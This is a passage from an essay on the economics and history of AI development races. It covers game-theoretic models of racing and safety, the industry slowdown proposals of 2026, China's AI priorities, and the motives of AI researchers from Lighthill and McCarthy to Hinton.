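A treaty has to do different things in the two games. In the stag hunt, each country only needs enough confidence that the other will hold back. If *q* is the chance that B holds back, A can expect 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from building, so it should hold back whenever *q* is above one in nine. Good inspections could provide that confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would build even if inspectors proved that B was complying, so a treaty also has to punish cheats. A country gains 2 points by cheating on a partner who complies. A penalty of 3 would deter it if inspectors caught every cheat, but if they caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

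A stag hunt can still end in a race. If a country that held back alone got −50 instead of 0, A would need to be more than 86% sure that B would hold back before doing so itself. Fear of a decisive defeat can therefore make a treaty fail even when both sides sincerely want it.

Katzke and Futerman choose the stag hunt because they assume that states care most about survival. A state that wanted supremacy, or a company that hoped for a monopoly on work done by machines, might value being the only one to build it far more highly. Competition between companies is probably closer to a prisoner's dilemma, unless their owners take the danger seriously.

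### How a close rival erodes safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume that several teams will build AI and ask how careful they will be. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

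A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, both know the capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

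$$s(1-e) \ge s-\Delta, \qquad \text{that is, as long as} \qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*. If the lead Δ is 0.2 and the enmity *e* is 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity to 0.5 raises the safety level to 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster to 60%. The follower loses in both cases, but its presence accounts for all of the risk, because the leader could take every precaution if it had no rival.

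Armstrong and colleagues also compare what teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

| | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no capabilities, even their own | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
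| Every team knows all of them | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

In every column, teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions, while teams that can't rank themselves have less to gain from cutting theirs. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capabilities or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and on how much capability matters. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams were close to this state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Teams now know more, because companies publish test scores for each new model and outsiders rank the models.

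Extra teams usually increase the danger, as they do throughout the table. They can reduce it when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

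These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or put safety on a scale from 0 to 1. The model is more useful for showing which factors matter, in particular how close the race is and how much each rival would hate to lose.

### When rivals can stop or watch each other

In this model a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival, and no team can decline to take part. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop both restrictions in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of winning.

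Both states pause out of self-interest if the downside of racing is large enough. Both race if it is small, and the temptation to race is greatest when they are almost level. In between, the states may face a stag hunt, in which each would pause if it were confident the other would too, or the leader may pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more attractive.

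They admit that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but argue that growing fear of AI is creating more. Anthony Aguirre, a co-author, has long argued against building AGI. They chose the 15% figure themselves, based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disaster. The exact figure affects the cost at which a pause becomes rational, but not their conclusion that a pause can be rational.

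*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when the danger is low, but racing can't last when the danger is high, because a firm gains more by slowing down to protect its future profits. At intermediate levels, either racing or slowing down can last, much as in a stag hunt. The firms in this model care only about profit, so even selfish owners could have a reason to slow down.

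Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of knowing a rival's progress. If a firm can improve its internal models for a while before anyone notices, it can build up a lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues have each team choose its safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close can only push the team to choose a lower one. Firms that move repeatedly can use the same knowledge to check that a rival is keeping its promise. The assumption of repeated moves fits AI companies better, because they release models several times a year and can change their plans in between.

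People seem to respond to what a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or drawing, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

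The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. But the odds that a player would choose unsafe development nearly doubled if their opponent's last move was unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but the evidence for this was weaker, reaching statistical significance in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company's mistake could hurt everyone.

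### Investors and worthless money

Shareholders may push a firm towards danger even if it has no rival. In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), the economist James Miller considered a company whose AGI might earn trillions but might also make money worthless, either by killing everyone or by creating a world with no use for property. The chance of money becoming worthless doesn't affect investors' choice between shares and cash, because both would then be worth nothing.

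Suppose a firm has a careful plan with a 10% chance of a $1 trillion profit and a 90% chance of ordinary bankruptcy. The firm's shares are worth about $100 billion. A reckless plan has the same 10% chance of success, a 40% chance of bankruptcy and a 50% chance of killing everyone. Money matters to investors only if they survive, and in those outcomes the reckless plan succeeds one time in five, so it makes the shares worth about $200 billion. Investors don't want to die, but someone who owns a few shares can't make the world safer by selling them, so their fear of death barely affects the price. Miller concluded that such a firm might even deliberately make its software incompatible with a framework for safe AGI.

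In a published reply, the economist Robin Hanson accepted Miller's logic but rejected his assumptions. Miller had imagined one listed company building a whole AGI at once and remaking the world overnight, which Hanson thought very unlikely. Hanson also observed that most private firms have a controlling shareholder who manages them and would probably think about futures in which money had lost its value. The arithmetic supports him too, because if the chance of a future without money is 1% instead of 50%, ignoring it changes the share price by only about 1%.

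Miller's argument has become more relevant since then, because the leading companies are selling shares to the public and their leaders discuss catastrophe. In September 2026 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went ahead with its filing. Ordinary pressure for growth probably affects both firms more than any calculation about the end of money.

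### What China wants from AI

The American case for racing depends on what China is trying to build. In *China is running multiple AI races*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kyle Chan (2026) argues that Chinese firms compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical products such as robots, while American firms invest heavily in data centres in pursuit of AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a two-sided race to AGI misleading for much the same reason.

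Official plans support this view. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), the government will expand its "AI Plus" programme until 2030, giving priority to uses such as mining, work at heights and emergency response. It has set up more than 30 national bases to test applications. The state news agency also reports that over 80% of key industries have adopted AI to some extent, though this figure doesn't measure how much work the AI does. These priorities suit a government that wants both economic growth and control over how people use the technology.

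Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. Roussel and colleagues report that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". He has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously as a goal, but not superintelligence. That description fits Tencent and Zhipu better than Alibaba.

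So the Chinese state mainly seeks applications, while at least some firms also seek AGI. American firms would face competition in either case, because a company can sell a general model to factories and offices without meaning to build a superintelligence. Cory Doctorow's *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026) cites an estimate that China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best American ones by only four months. That is a good reason for an American company to worry about its sales, but much weaker evidence that Beijing is about to seize a decisive military advantage.

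Chinese officials also appear to share some American fears. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown. A few days later President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's account of the meeting gave little detail. If both governments fear losing control of AI, their situation is closer to a stag hunt than the people Thompson describes believe.

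A mistaken belief about a rival can keep a project going for years. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, because they feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

### Winning something nobody can control

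In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman reply that the assumptions behind such a race are also reasons to avoid it.

They argue that a race for superintelligence makes sense if the first state to have it could defeat all the others. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very fast leap in ability. But a fast leap leaves researchers the least time to work out how to control the system, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail. The greater the system's supposed military advantage, the more dangerous it is to lose control of it, because a system that can defeat any army can also defeat its owner's.

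Katzke and Futerman see two further dangers in racing. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the leading country's data centres before the project was finished. If the rival could steal the research, it would have less reason to attack, but the leading country would lose its advantage. The few people in control of a successful system would also gain as much power over their own country as over its enemies, so an American victory could end democracy in the United States.

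The argument works well against anyone who expects a sudden, decisive advantage and gives little thought to control. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) makes the same objection to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who warns both that AI could escape human control and that China must not lead in it. But the argument doesn't show that a government that has already weighed the danger is wrong to build. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States builds despite a 10% chance of losing control. If haste raised that to 15%, building would still look safer than accepting a 20% chance that China got there first.

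A government could also want to stay ahead for ordinary economic or military reasons, without expecting total dominance. Katzke and Futerman accept this but distinguish a general lead in technology from a race to superintelligence. They think inspectors could tell the two apart because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This is more plausible for a secret government laboratory than for today's companies, which use the same kind of data centre to develop their most advanced systems and to serve office customers.

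Their best suggestion is to make the rival's behaviour easier to predict. In their example, a reliable inspection that cut the estimated chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, even without any progress on controlling AI.

### What the companies proposed in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the idea. Amodei proposed three steps:

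- Each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

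Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that companies could already slow down by themselves, but competition, profit and a White House worried about China all discourage it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) traces those talks to a July essay by Hassabis, who wanted something like the American financial industry's self-regulator.

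Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead, or Chinese projects would overtake them. The four-month lead that Doctorow cites would allow a slowdown of about four months, but Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two". He therefore also asked Washington to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to crack down on smuggling.

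In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, restrictions on chips should increase the lead, Δ, and so let the leader be more careful. They may also increase enmity, *e*. If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.33. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...". We can't tell from one angry statement how much enmity rose, but a policy that depends on a larger lead should take the increase into account.

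*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders told Axios the race between labs, companies and countries might be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. Goldman Sachs expected the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and companies need better models than their competitors' to earn that back. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, said he did not believe AI could be scaled up safely. He said companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve models, and that employees who invited him to speak were asking themselves, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?"

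Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect of the software company Palantir, disagreed. He thought people could work out how to scale the models safely, partly by making them open. Neither man worked at a company building the leading models, so their comments are limited evidence of what current employees there think. Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and showed no interest in slowing down.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei still rejected a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. His position remains a clear example of the racing argument, since he considers the technology dangerous enough to slow down but thinks a rival's version would be worse.

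### Who gains from the warnings

Doctorow thinks the companies fear competition more than they fear their products. Customers can easily switch chatbots, so each company has to keep spending on better models to maintain its position, which he calls a "Red Queen's race". The companies would all gain by agreeing to stop competing, but American antitrust law forbids such a pact, and Chinese open-weight models would take their customers. He thinks fear of superintelligence could persuade the government to permit the pact and keep out the Chinese models.

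He criticizes talk of danger more than talk of a race, but the two arguments complement each other. A company can warn of danger to seek permission to coordinate with its competitors, and warn of China to seek restrictions on foreign ones. Amodei's essay does both. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese models that chip restrictions would hold back. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei proposed rules for everyone else.

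Doctorow's case is weaker where he doubts that companies like Anthropic can ever make money from their models, since Anthropic's cash flow has already turned positive. His point about switching costs is stronger, because they could trap profitable companies too. The larger problem is that someone in Amodei's position who sincerely feared both a loss of control and a Chinese lead would also want companies to coordinate and China to have fewer chips, so his proposals could be right even if they benefit him.

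Evidence about the companies' motives has to come from their choices to give something up. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, saying that otherwise people would know they were seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, which means giving up some privacy but doesn't necessarily lose it any customers. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they would have to know how far ahead Anthropic would otherwise have been.

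## Curiosity, prestige and the wish to build a mind

Researchers tried to build general machine intelligence for decades before anyone could sell it. They needed salaries and grants, but a talented mathematician could often have earned more elsewhere, so some of them presumably wanted something besides money. People sometimes say that such builders want the thing itself. That could mean any of four motives, and one person may have several of them:

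- understanding how minds work
- the pleasure of solving a hard problem
- credit for being first
- the wish to create a mind

A researcher might spend ten years working on a machine that could learn any subject, then see a rival team announce that it has built one and publish a full explanation. If she wanted to understand minds, this is wonderful news. If she enjoyed working on the problem, she has lost it, because someone else has solved it. If she wanted credit, she has lost nearly all of it. If she wanted such a mind to exist, she has her wish, unless she also wanted to be the one who made it.

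Now suppose she builds the machine herself but can't explain why it works. She gets the credit and has perhaps built a mind, but she hasn't gained much understanding. This is closer to what has happened with large language models. Engineers know how they train these models but only partly understand how the trained models produce their answers.

The wish to create a mind is the strangest of the four and the easiest to confuse with the others. In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, old Rossum tries to make an artificial human to prove that God is unnecessary. A younger Rossum, an engineer, sees that a simpler creature would make a cheaper worker, and the company sells his version.

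### Lighthill's report on British AI research

In 1972 the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, was receiving more and more grant applications for AI research. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the Council published his report in 1973.

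In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) sorted the research into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading printed text. Category C used computers to test theories about the brain and nervous system. Category B, "Building Robots", was supposed to connect the other two. He used "robot" to mean a device or program that imitated human abilities but had no useful job, such as one that stacked coloured blocks.

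Lighthill thought that automation and brain research had made respectable progress, though less than researchers had hoped. He judged robot building by its contribution to those two fields, which he concluded was small. He thought general programs failed because of the "combinatorial explosion". A program that must put five steps in the right order has 120 possibilities to consider, but with 15 steps it has 1.3 trillion. Programs did well only when people had supplied detailed knowledge of the subject, and a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

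The Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) describes Lighthill as dismissive of "pure" research into AI. He praised brain research for pursuing knowledge "for its own sake", so he did not object to pure research in general. He complained that the robot builders were neither doing anything useful nor learning much about brains, and so he wondered why they built robots.

He guessed at several motives. Artificial people had captivated the public since medieval tales of the homunculus, and scientists might feel obliged to provide some. Some able researchers had always thought the enterprise precarious or even "crazy", but the long odds attracted them. He also mentioned the idea that men do creative work to make up for being unable to give birth. If so, building robots would be the ideal compensation. As evidence, he observed that most robots operated in something like a child's world, where they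 played games, did puzzles and built towers of bricks. He suggested that a builder's feeling for a robot was "pseudomaternal rather than Pygmalion-like", closer to a mother's love than to that of the mythical sculptor who fell in love with his own statue.

Lighthill called the hypothesis about childbirth highly uncertain, and his report gives a better explanation for the bricks. The computers of the time could hardly cope with an ordinary room, and games let researchers test ideas without programming a lot of irrelevant detail. Researchers would probably have chosen bricks even if they had no parental feelings.

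The letters Lighthill received are better evidence that some people wanted to create a mind. Scientists he respected made grand predictions in them, and one described AI as "another step in the general process of evolution". Someone who believes that sees AI as more than an interesting problem. So do the computer scientist Richard Sutton and others who now welcome machines as successors to humanity. But Lighthill quoted the letters as examples of wild forecasting, and he didn't say how many researchers agreed with them.

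### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill had left out the field's main subject, the structure of information and of problem solving, "independently of applications and independently of its realization in animals or humans". Good chess, for instance, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, so a scientist can study looking ahead without studying either. Lighthill might have recognised the idea from his own field, where people can study how a wing produces lift without studying birds or selling aircraft.

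McCarthy also gave an example of a finding from such research. The first chess programmers assumed, as Lighthill still did, that a program's skill lay in the formula it used to score positions. Experiments showed that choosing which moves to examine mattered more. Programs usually made mistakes because they had overlooked a line of play, not because they had misjudged the final position. We learn something about problem solving from this finding, but little about brains, and few customers would be interested in it.

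McCarthy's reply is a good answer to Lighthill's claim that robot building had to serve automation or brain research, but it is weaker evidence of what researchers wanted. McCarthy was describing what "is or should be" their main activity, and he complained that many of them did something else. He ignored Lighthill's guesses about the builders' psychology. He said that the "intrinsic interest" of AI often attracted mathematicians, but they may have wanted to understand minds or simply liked hard problems.

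Neither man's forecasts settle the dispute. Lighthill reported that most people who had studied the work did not expect highly general learning systems in the twentieth century, and none appeared. He refused to speculate about later dates. McCarthy mentioned a £250 bet on the progress of chess programs by 1978, which he lost when the chess master David Levy beat the best program that year. He also expected that someone would eventually invent an adequate general method. That looks like the better long-term prediction, given the general-purpose systems of the 2020s.

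### Credit for being first

McCarthy thought that much of AI had the "look ma, no hands" disease. Someone would get a computer to do something no computer had done before and publish a paper about it, often without a coherent account of how the program worked. Such a paper establishes who was first but adds little to anyone's understanding. McCarthy complained that a research newsletter printed the scores of a computer chess tournament as if the programs were human players, when he wanted to know why a program had missed the right move.

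Companies want credit too, usually because it helps them sell things. Lighthill believed that large computer manufacturers had put considerable resources into chess programs because a victory over a strong player would advertise their machines. IBM got such a victory with Deep Blue in 1997. After its Watson system won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM committed more than a billion dollars to developing it, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). For a scientist, fame can be an end in itself, though it also brings grants and job offers.

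The wish for credit can start a race among people who care about neither money nor military power. A team that finishes a month after its rival may lose nearly all the recognition, even though waiting for it would have delayed the machine by only a month. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that cared only about being first would have the highest possible enmity, so a leader with a close rival would give up most of its precautions. Teams that only wanted the machine to exist, or wanted to learn how it worked, would have no enmity, and the leader could be as careful as it liked. Researchers who want to understand minds should therefore find it easier to slow down than researchers who want to be famous. People who love the puzzle are somewhere in between, since they want to be the ones who solve it.

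### What AGI projects said they wanted

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Seth Baum tried to find every active AGI project and record its goals. He searched journals, conference proceedings, earlier surveys and the web, and found 45 projects in 30 countries. The stated goals tended to be advancing knowledge for university projects and benefiting humanity for company projects.

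Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the exercise with a wider search. They added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found 72 projects that had been active at some point since 2018. They recorded a goal only if a project or its members had explicitly stated it in public, and a project could have several. "Humanitarian" meant building AGI to benefit humanity as a whole. "Intellectualist" meant building it as an intellectual accomplishment or using it for intellectual purposes. They also reclassified Baum's projects and added others that he had missed:

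| Stated goal | 45 projects Baum found in 2017 | 70 projects active in 2017, after the wider search | 72 projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectualist | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| None identified | 10 | 17 | 18 |

Humanitarian goals overtook intellectual ones mainly because the wider search found many small companies. Among the projects in the last two columns, the share with humanitarian goals rose only from 47% to 53%, and the share with intellectual goals fell from 40% to 36%.

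Only three of the 72 projects gave profit as a goal, although 45 of the projects belonged to companies. Three companies explicitly rejected it. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspected that more companies wanted profit, because several talked about selling AGI as a product. In *Keep the Future Human*, however, Aguirre calls most companies "quite honest" about seeking profits as well as productivity for society. Companies may be more honest about profit in a prospectus, which has to show investors how they will get their money back, than on a start-up's website, which has to appeal to recruits and the public.

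Nine projects had military links, and eight of those stated intellectual goals. Six of the eight were at universities and two at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The ninth, Cyc, was a company project with humanitarian goals that had done terrorism analysis for American defence agencies. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted any military connection, however slight, and most were grants for basic research from bodies such as DARPA. A navy may fund such a project in the hope of military uses, while the professor who runs it wants a model of human thought. The researchers could not establish whether 61 of the other projects had military links.

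These goals are weak evidence of motives because a project's audience affects what it says. Professors may talk about knowledge to win grants, and start-ups may talk about humanity to hire idealistic engineers. Twelve of the 15 university projects stated intellectual goals, and 26 of the 45 company projects stated humanitarian ones. We would expect this pattern if each group were saying what its audience wanted to hear, but also if people who wanted knowledge preferred to work at universities. We can't determine which explanation is right from published statements. These statements are even less useful for finding people who want fame, since no project said that it was building AGI for its builders' personal benefit.

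The categories also combine different motives. A project could count as intellectualist if its members wanted to understand minds, wanted the achievement of building AGI, or wanted AGI to prove theorems for them. Five projects had "transhumanist" goals, meaning they aimed to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI itself. These goals come closest to wanting a new mind for its own sake.

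The counts also give a hobbyist's project the same weight as Google DeepMind, though the largest projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless a project explicitly aimed at AGI. Deep learning has since produced all the leading general-purpose systems, so both surveys are now mainly of historical interest.

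### Newer evidence about researchers

There is little recent data on why AI researchers do their work. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a University College London survey of their values and hopes for AI, observed that very few people had tried to find out what AI researchers think. *Optimists at Heart* (2022) asked researchers who study AI in games about their motives, but received only 27 replies after writing to 114 authors and warned readers to treat the numbers as anecdotal.

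Curiosity may bring people into a field and then matter less once they work in it. *Why Do We Code?* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people in software engineering, 14 of whom described curiosity as a reason for studying the subject. Curiosity did not appear among their reasons for doing the job, although passion and creativity appeared at both stages. AI researchers could easily be different, because their work has more open questions than most programming.

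*What is Work For?* (2026), a survey supported by Google DeepMind, provides a comparison with workers in general. It covered 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. A third of the workers valued their job mainly for its own sake, just over a quarter for the money, nearly a quarter for the social side and 17% for status. Most said they would leave if they were guaranteed an income equal to their current salary, but a fifth would stay even if they were guaranteed 120% of it.

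If AI researchers resemble other workers, about half of them are motivated mainly by interest in the work or by status. They may well be more devoted than average, since they trained for years before they earned much. But leading AI companies pay far better than most employers, which would attract more people who want money.

We could learn more from what researchers give up. Someone who turns down $500,000 a year to improve online advertising and takes $400,000 to work on general intelligence must value something about the second job at $100,000 a year or more. Even then, what she values might be the prestige, or company shares that she expects to rise.

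### "Technically sweet"

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory during the Manhattan Project, gave the best-known description of how a problem can tempt people. In 1949 he advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, partly because the existing design looked unlikely to work. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and Oppenheimer dropped his opposition. He told a security hearing in 1954, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success.

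The hydrogen bomb would have killed just as many people with either design, so the elegance of the solution may have changed Oppenheimer's mind. But holding back also became more dangerous once a design looked workable, because Soviet physicists might find it too. Oppenheimer also had a reason to stress the technical side, because his accusers suspected he had obstructed the bomb out of disloyalty.

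Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, used similar words in 2015. According to The New Yorker, he told Nick Bostrom after a meeting at the Royal Society in London that political systems would use AI "to terrorize people". Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

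Hinton's remark is more believable than a mission statement because it does him no credit, and he could have given more respectable reasons. But he also expected AI no sooner than 2070, so following his curiosity may have seemed fairly harmless. In 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. His remark is about discovery, so it doesn't show that he wanted a new kind of mind to exist.

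Hinton's later comments support the same reading. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, Rogelberg (2026) reports Hinton's view that short-term profits drive the owners of AI companies, while researchers work on whatever makes them curious. Hinton described researchers as having "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise things in images or make convincing videos. People can pursue such goals for a whole career without wanting to build a general mind, even if their results help someone else build one.

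Hinton knows many AI researchers, so his opinion of them carries some weight, but he was describing other people's motives. He is less convincing about the owners. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue, so anyone investing in it for profit must expect to wait.

### Curiosity and other people's money

Researchers driven by curiosity have long depended on others for funding. Lighthill was advising a council that could refuse them grants, and he predicted that robot building would lose its prestige and then its funding. Support for AI in Britain shrank after his report.

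Curiosity had its greatest influence when the work was cheap. Researchers struggled for decades to get deep learning to work on the hardware they had. Large datasets and fast, inexpensive processors transformed it from about 2010, and those processors existed because millions of people wanted better video games. Few investors would have funded the earlier work for so long, but Hinton and a few others kept at it, so the idea was ready when the hardware arrived.

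The largest experiments now cost more than any university group could raise. Governments sometimes spend billions to satisfy curiosity, and the James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion. But four technology companies planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for 2026, and even if only half of it went to AI, no research council could match it. Curiosity can sustain a small project without customers, but not a large data centre. In the 2020 survey, 30 of the 72 projects had roughly five full-time staff or fewer.

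At this scale, curiosity probably does more to attract staff than to determine what a company builds. Researchers may accept lower pay or work harder if the problems are interesting. They still choose methods and test ideas on small models, where a failure costs little, but managers then decide which ideas justify an expensive training run.

The researchers may hardly notice this control, because solving the problems they enjoy often leads to products that sell. Hinton's examples of what made people curious were recognising images and generating videos, and both are now commercial products. Conflict is more likely over questions like McCarthy's, such as why a program missed the right move. Companies pay people to study how their models work, partly because this can make the models more reliable. But a researcher would have trouble finding an employer willing to spend a billion dollars on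 understanding a model that nobody planned to sell.

Scarce skills give some researchers a say in how a company uses their work. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for half a billion dollars, it wanted the people as much as the technology, so the founders could set terms. They insisted that nobody use DeepMind's research for espionage or defence, and that an ethics board oversee the work as it approached its goal. Yet by July 2025 Google had accepted a Pentagon contract for advanced AI, and DeepMind develops Google's main models. The founders had much more bargaining power before Google owned their laboratory and paid for its computers.

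## Intelligence as a means to every goal

According to Fortune, Demis Hassabis started DeepMind in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. After Google bought the company, IBTimes UK reported that Hassabis compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme and said it would pursue this mission with general-purpose learning machines.

This slogan starts with the tool, whereas most inventors start with a problem and look for a tool to solve it. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) discusses the questions that obsessed Hassabis as a child, such as what time and gravity are. Curiosity was his motive, but he still wanted AI as a means, because he hoped it would help answer those questions.

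DeepMind's best-known scientific success, AlphaFold 2, supports only part of the slogan. The program predicted the shapes of proteins, which biologists had been trying to do for 50 years, and Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for it. It is good evidence that AI can help science, but weaker evidence that this requires a general system, because DeepMind built it for that one problem.

### Why people with different goals want the same thing

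A cancer charity, an air force and a smuggling ring have little in common, but all three would do better with more accurate forecasts and better plans. The argument behind the slogan generalises from cases like these:

- Almost any goal is easier to reach with better planning and more knowledge.
- A more intelligent system plans better and finds out more.
- So almost anyone with a goal has a reason to want more intelligence at their disposal.

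If this is right, an employer who wants cheaper bookkeeping and a physicist who wants to understand dark matter can support the same project without agreeing on anything else. Demand also continues after a machine has mastered a particular job. A household with a dishwasher rarely wants a second one, but a firm whose AI does the accounts may want it to check contracts next. OpenAI makes a similar argument to customers, saying that better models let a business fix processes that used to take too much specialist time, though it has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells the models.

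OpenAI's researchers seem to have plenty of uses for spare computing power. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power that went to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that more work on other models offset about 85% of the fall.

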